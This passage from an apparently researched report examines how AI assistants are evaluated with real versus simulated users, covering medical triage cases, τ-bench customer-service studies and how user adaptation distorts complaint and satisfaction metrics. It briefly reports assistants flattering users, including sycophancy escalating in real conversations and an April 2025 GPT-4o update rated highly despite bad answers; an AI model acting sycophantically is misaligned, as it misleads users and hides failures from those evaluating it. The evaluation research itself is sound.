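Hua and colleagues argue that most medical evaluations of models begin after someone has turned a vague complaint into a clear case, and so skip a stage where models can fail. To show this, they wrote four cases that open with a vague or misleading message. In one, a vomiting patient suspects food poisoning but has diabetes and has skipped an insulin injection.

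In July 2026, the researchers ran each case once on three models. In 9 of the 12 conversations, the first reply included advice on home care before the patient had answered any question. None of the models began the vomiting case by asking about chronic illness or medication. They then added a short instruction to ask the most urgent questions first. With this instruction, none of the first replies included home care advice, but only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about chronic illness or medication in its first reply.

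When the opening message was "chest hurt", the models were more careful and gave emergency warnings straight away. The problem therefore seems to arise mainly when the user's description sounds harmless. Four cases are too few to estimate how often this happens, but a test that starts with a complete medical history could not detect it. The problem could also be absent from experienced users' logs, because people who have learned to mention their medication will get better advice, even if newcomers still don't.

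Expert users do not necessarily do better than the model either. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes two randomised trials in which physicians did better with AI than with their usual resources, but did not clearly outperform the AI alone. A model's score therefore cannot substitute for the score of a patient or doctor using it.

### Simulated users

Recruiting people for every test is expensive, so many developers have a language model play the user. *SimulatorArena* (2025) judges these simulators by whether their messages resemble those of real users and whether assistants get similar ratings with simulated and real users. In comparisons from 2026, simulators were usually easier to work with than people.

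*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared real and simulated users on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents in which a language model normally plays the customer. The study had 451 people and 31 simulators play the customer in the same 165 airline and shopping tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable. Simulators tended to give more details in each message and to be more polite. Short messages made up 29% of what people wrote, but only 1% of what GPT-4o wrote as the customer.

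Zhou and colleagues also asked people whether the agent had done its job. τ-bench scores this automatically by comparing the final database state with the expected one. Of the runs that τ-bench scored as failures, people judged 70.6% successful, and of those it scored as successes, they judged 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful. The researchers conclude that the automatic score misses much of what matters to users, such as whether the agent correctly refused a request that violated company policy. But some of the 70.6% could also be invisible failures, where the customer left satisfied although the agent had made the wrong booking. Resolving these disagreements would take a third person who can see both the conversation and the database.

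Simulated users can make an agent look better or worse than it does with people. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested a GPT-4o agent on τ-bench's shopping tasks. Changing only the model that played the customer moved the success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. They then had people play the customer in 18 of the tasks. The agent succeeded with 39.0% of US participants on tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs, and with 30.8% on tasks where it had failed every simulated run.

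Some of the second difference is probably due to chance. The researchers ran each task only five times with a simulated user, so a task could end up in the hardest group through bad luck and then go better later with any user. Chance explains less of the shortfall on the moderately difficult tasks.

The agent also succeeded less often with US participants who spoke African American Vernacular English (39.4%) than with those who spoke Standard American English (50.6%). A developer who relied on one simulated customer would miss this difference and would also get an inaccurate picture of why conversations fail. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with real customers and 45 with simulated ones. They attributed 62.2% of the failures with real customers mainly to the customer, often because of misunderstandings or half-followed instructions, compared with 40.0% of the failures with simulated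 customers.

In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) found similar problems outside customer service. They compared 1,000 real conversations on 16 subjects with simulated conversations about the same tasks. Simulated users tended to reveal more about themselves and gave much more positive feedback. Most also wrote far more than real users, who averaged 150 words per conversation. UserLM, a model trained to imitate users, came closest to real behaviour overall, although its training data came from one of the two collections the researchers used for comparison. In Zhou and colleagues' tasks, UserLM resembled people less than the best general-purpose models did.

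Simulated users may be better for comparing models than for predicting how a particular person will react. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people from 52 countries talk with four assistants and rank them, then had GPT-4o play each person. As a group, the simulated users rated the assistants much as the real ones did. But GPT-4o identified a person's favourite only 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. When it also had to write the person's side of the conversation, its accuracy fell to 32.3%.

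The simulated conversations also lacked a feedback loop that appeared in the real ones. In real conversations, when either the user or the assistant was more sycophantic towards the other, the reply tended to be more sycophantic too. With simulated users, the assistant became less sycophantic after a more sycophantic message from the user. A developer who used these simulators to look for escalating flattery could therefore have missed it. The effects were small, and the researchers estimated them from the order of messages, without experimentally varying the users' sycophancy. GPT-4o is also an old model, so newer simulators may do better.

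These comparisons all cover single conversations or short sessions, so none tests whether a simulator can imitate a user with months of experience. A simulated bookkeeper would ask for a freight forecast if instructed to, but Ines no longer would. Simulators are therefore useful for finding failures on tasks that people avoid, but not for predicting which tasks those will be. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check the conclusions.

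### Which measures are most exposed

Users' adaptation distorts counts of complaints, corrections and thumbs-down ratings the most, because every kind of adaptation described here can reduce them while the model stays the same. Satisfaction among current users is nearly as unreliable, because it leaves out people who quit. It can also be high when the answers are bad, as OpenAI found with the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

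When an AI model judges success from transcripts, the result depends less on whether users complain. It still depends on their prompts, their tasks and who keeps using the assistant. This is one reason the higher success rates of Claude's long-standing users are hard to interpret. The judge may also count a user's thanks or silence as success when the assistant failed.

People's estimates of how much AI helps them have a different weakness, because nobody sees how the same work would have gone without it. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable a year later. METR's own staff reported the smallest change of any group, possibly because they knew of earlier research in which people misjudged their gains.

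Adaptation affects evaluations least when the tasks are fixed and the results are checked independently. But if a test involves no users, its results can differ from what people achieve with the model by as much as they did in the medical trial.

There is direct evidence for some of the steps by which adaptation could hide failures, but not for others. The DALL-E experiment showed by direct comparison that users' prompts can produce much of an improvement that evaluators might credit to the model. Potts and Sudhof showed that users do not react to many failures, but they did not compare the same people's early and late conversations, so their results do not show that users react less as they gain experience. The closest evidence for such a change is Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands, which testers refused less often later in a session. METR's conclusion that its study missed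 some of AI's benefits depends on developers' accounts of the tasks they withheld.

No published study seems to have measured both actual and reported errors for the same users over several months. The claim that adaptation makes assistants look more reliable than they are is therefore an inference, though a plausible one wherever a company relies on complaints to detect errors. A provider could test it by having experts check a random sample of the answers each user received in the first month and again in the sixth. If reported errors fell faster than the errors the experts found, users would be reporting a smaller share of the assistant's failures.
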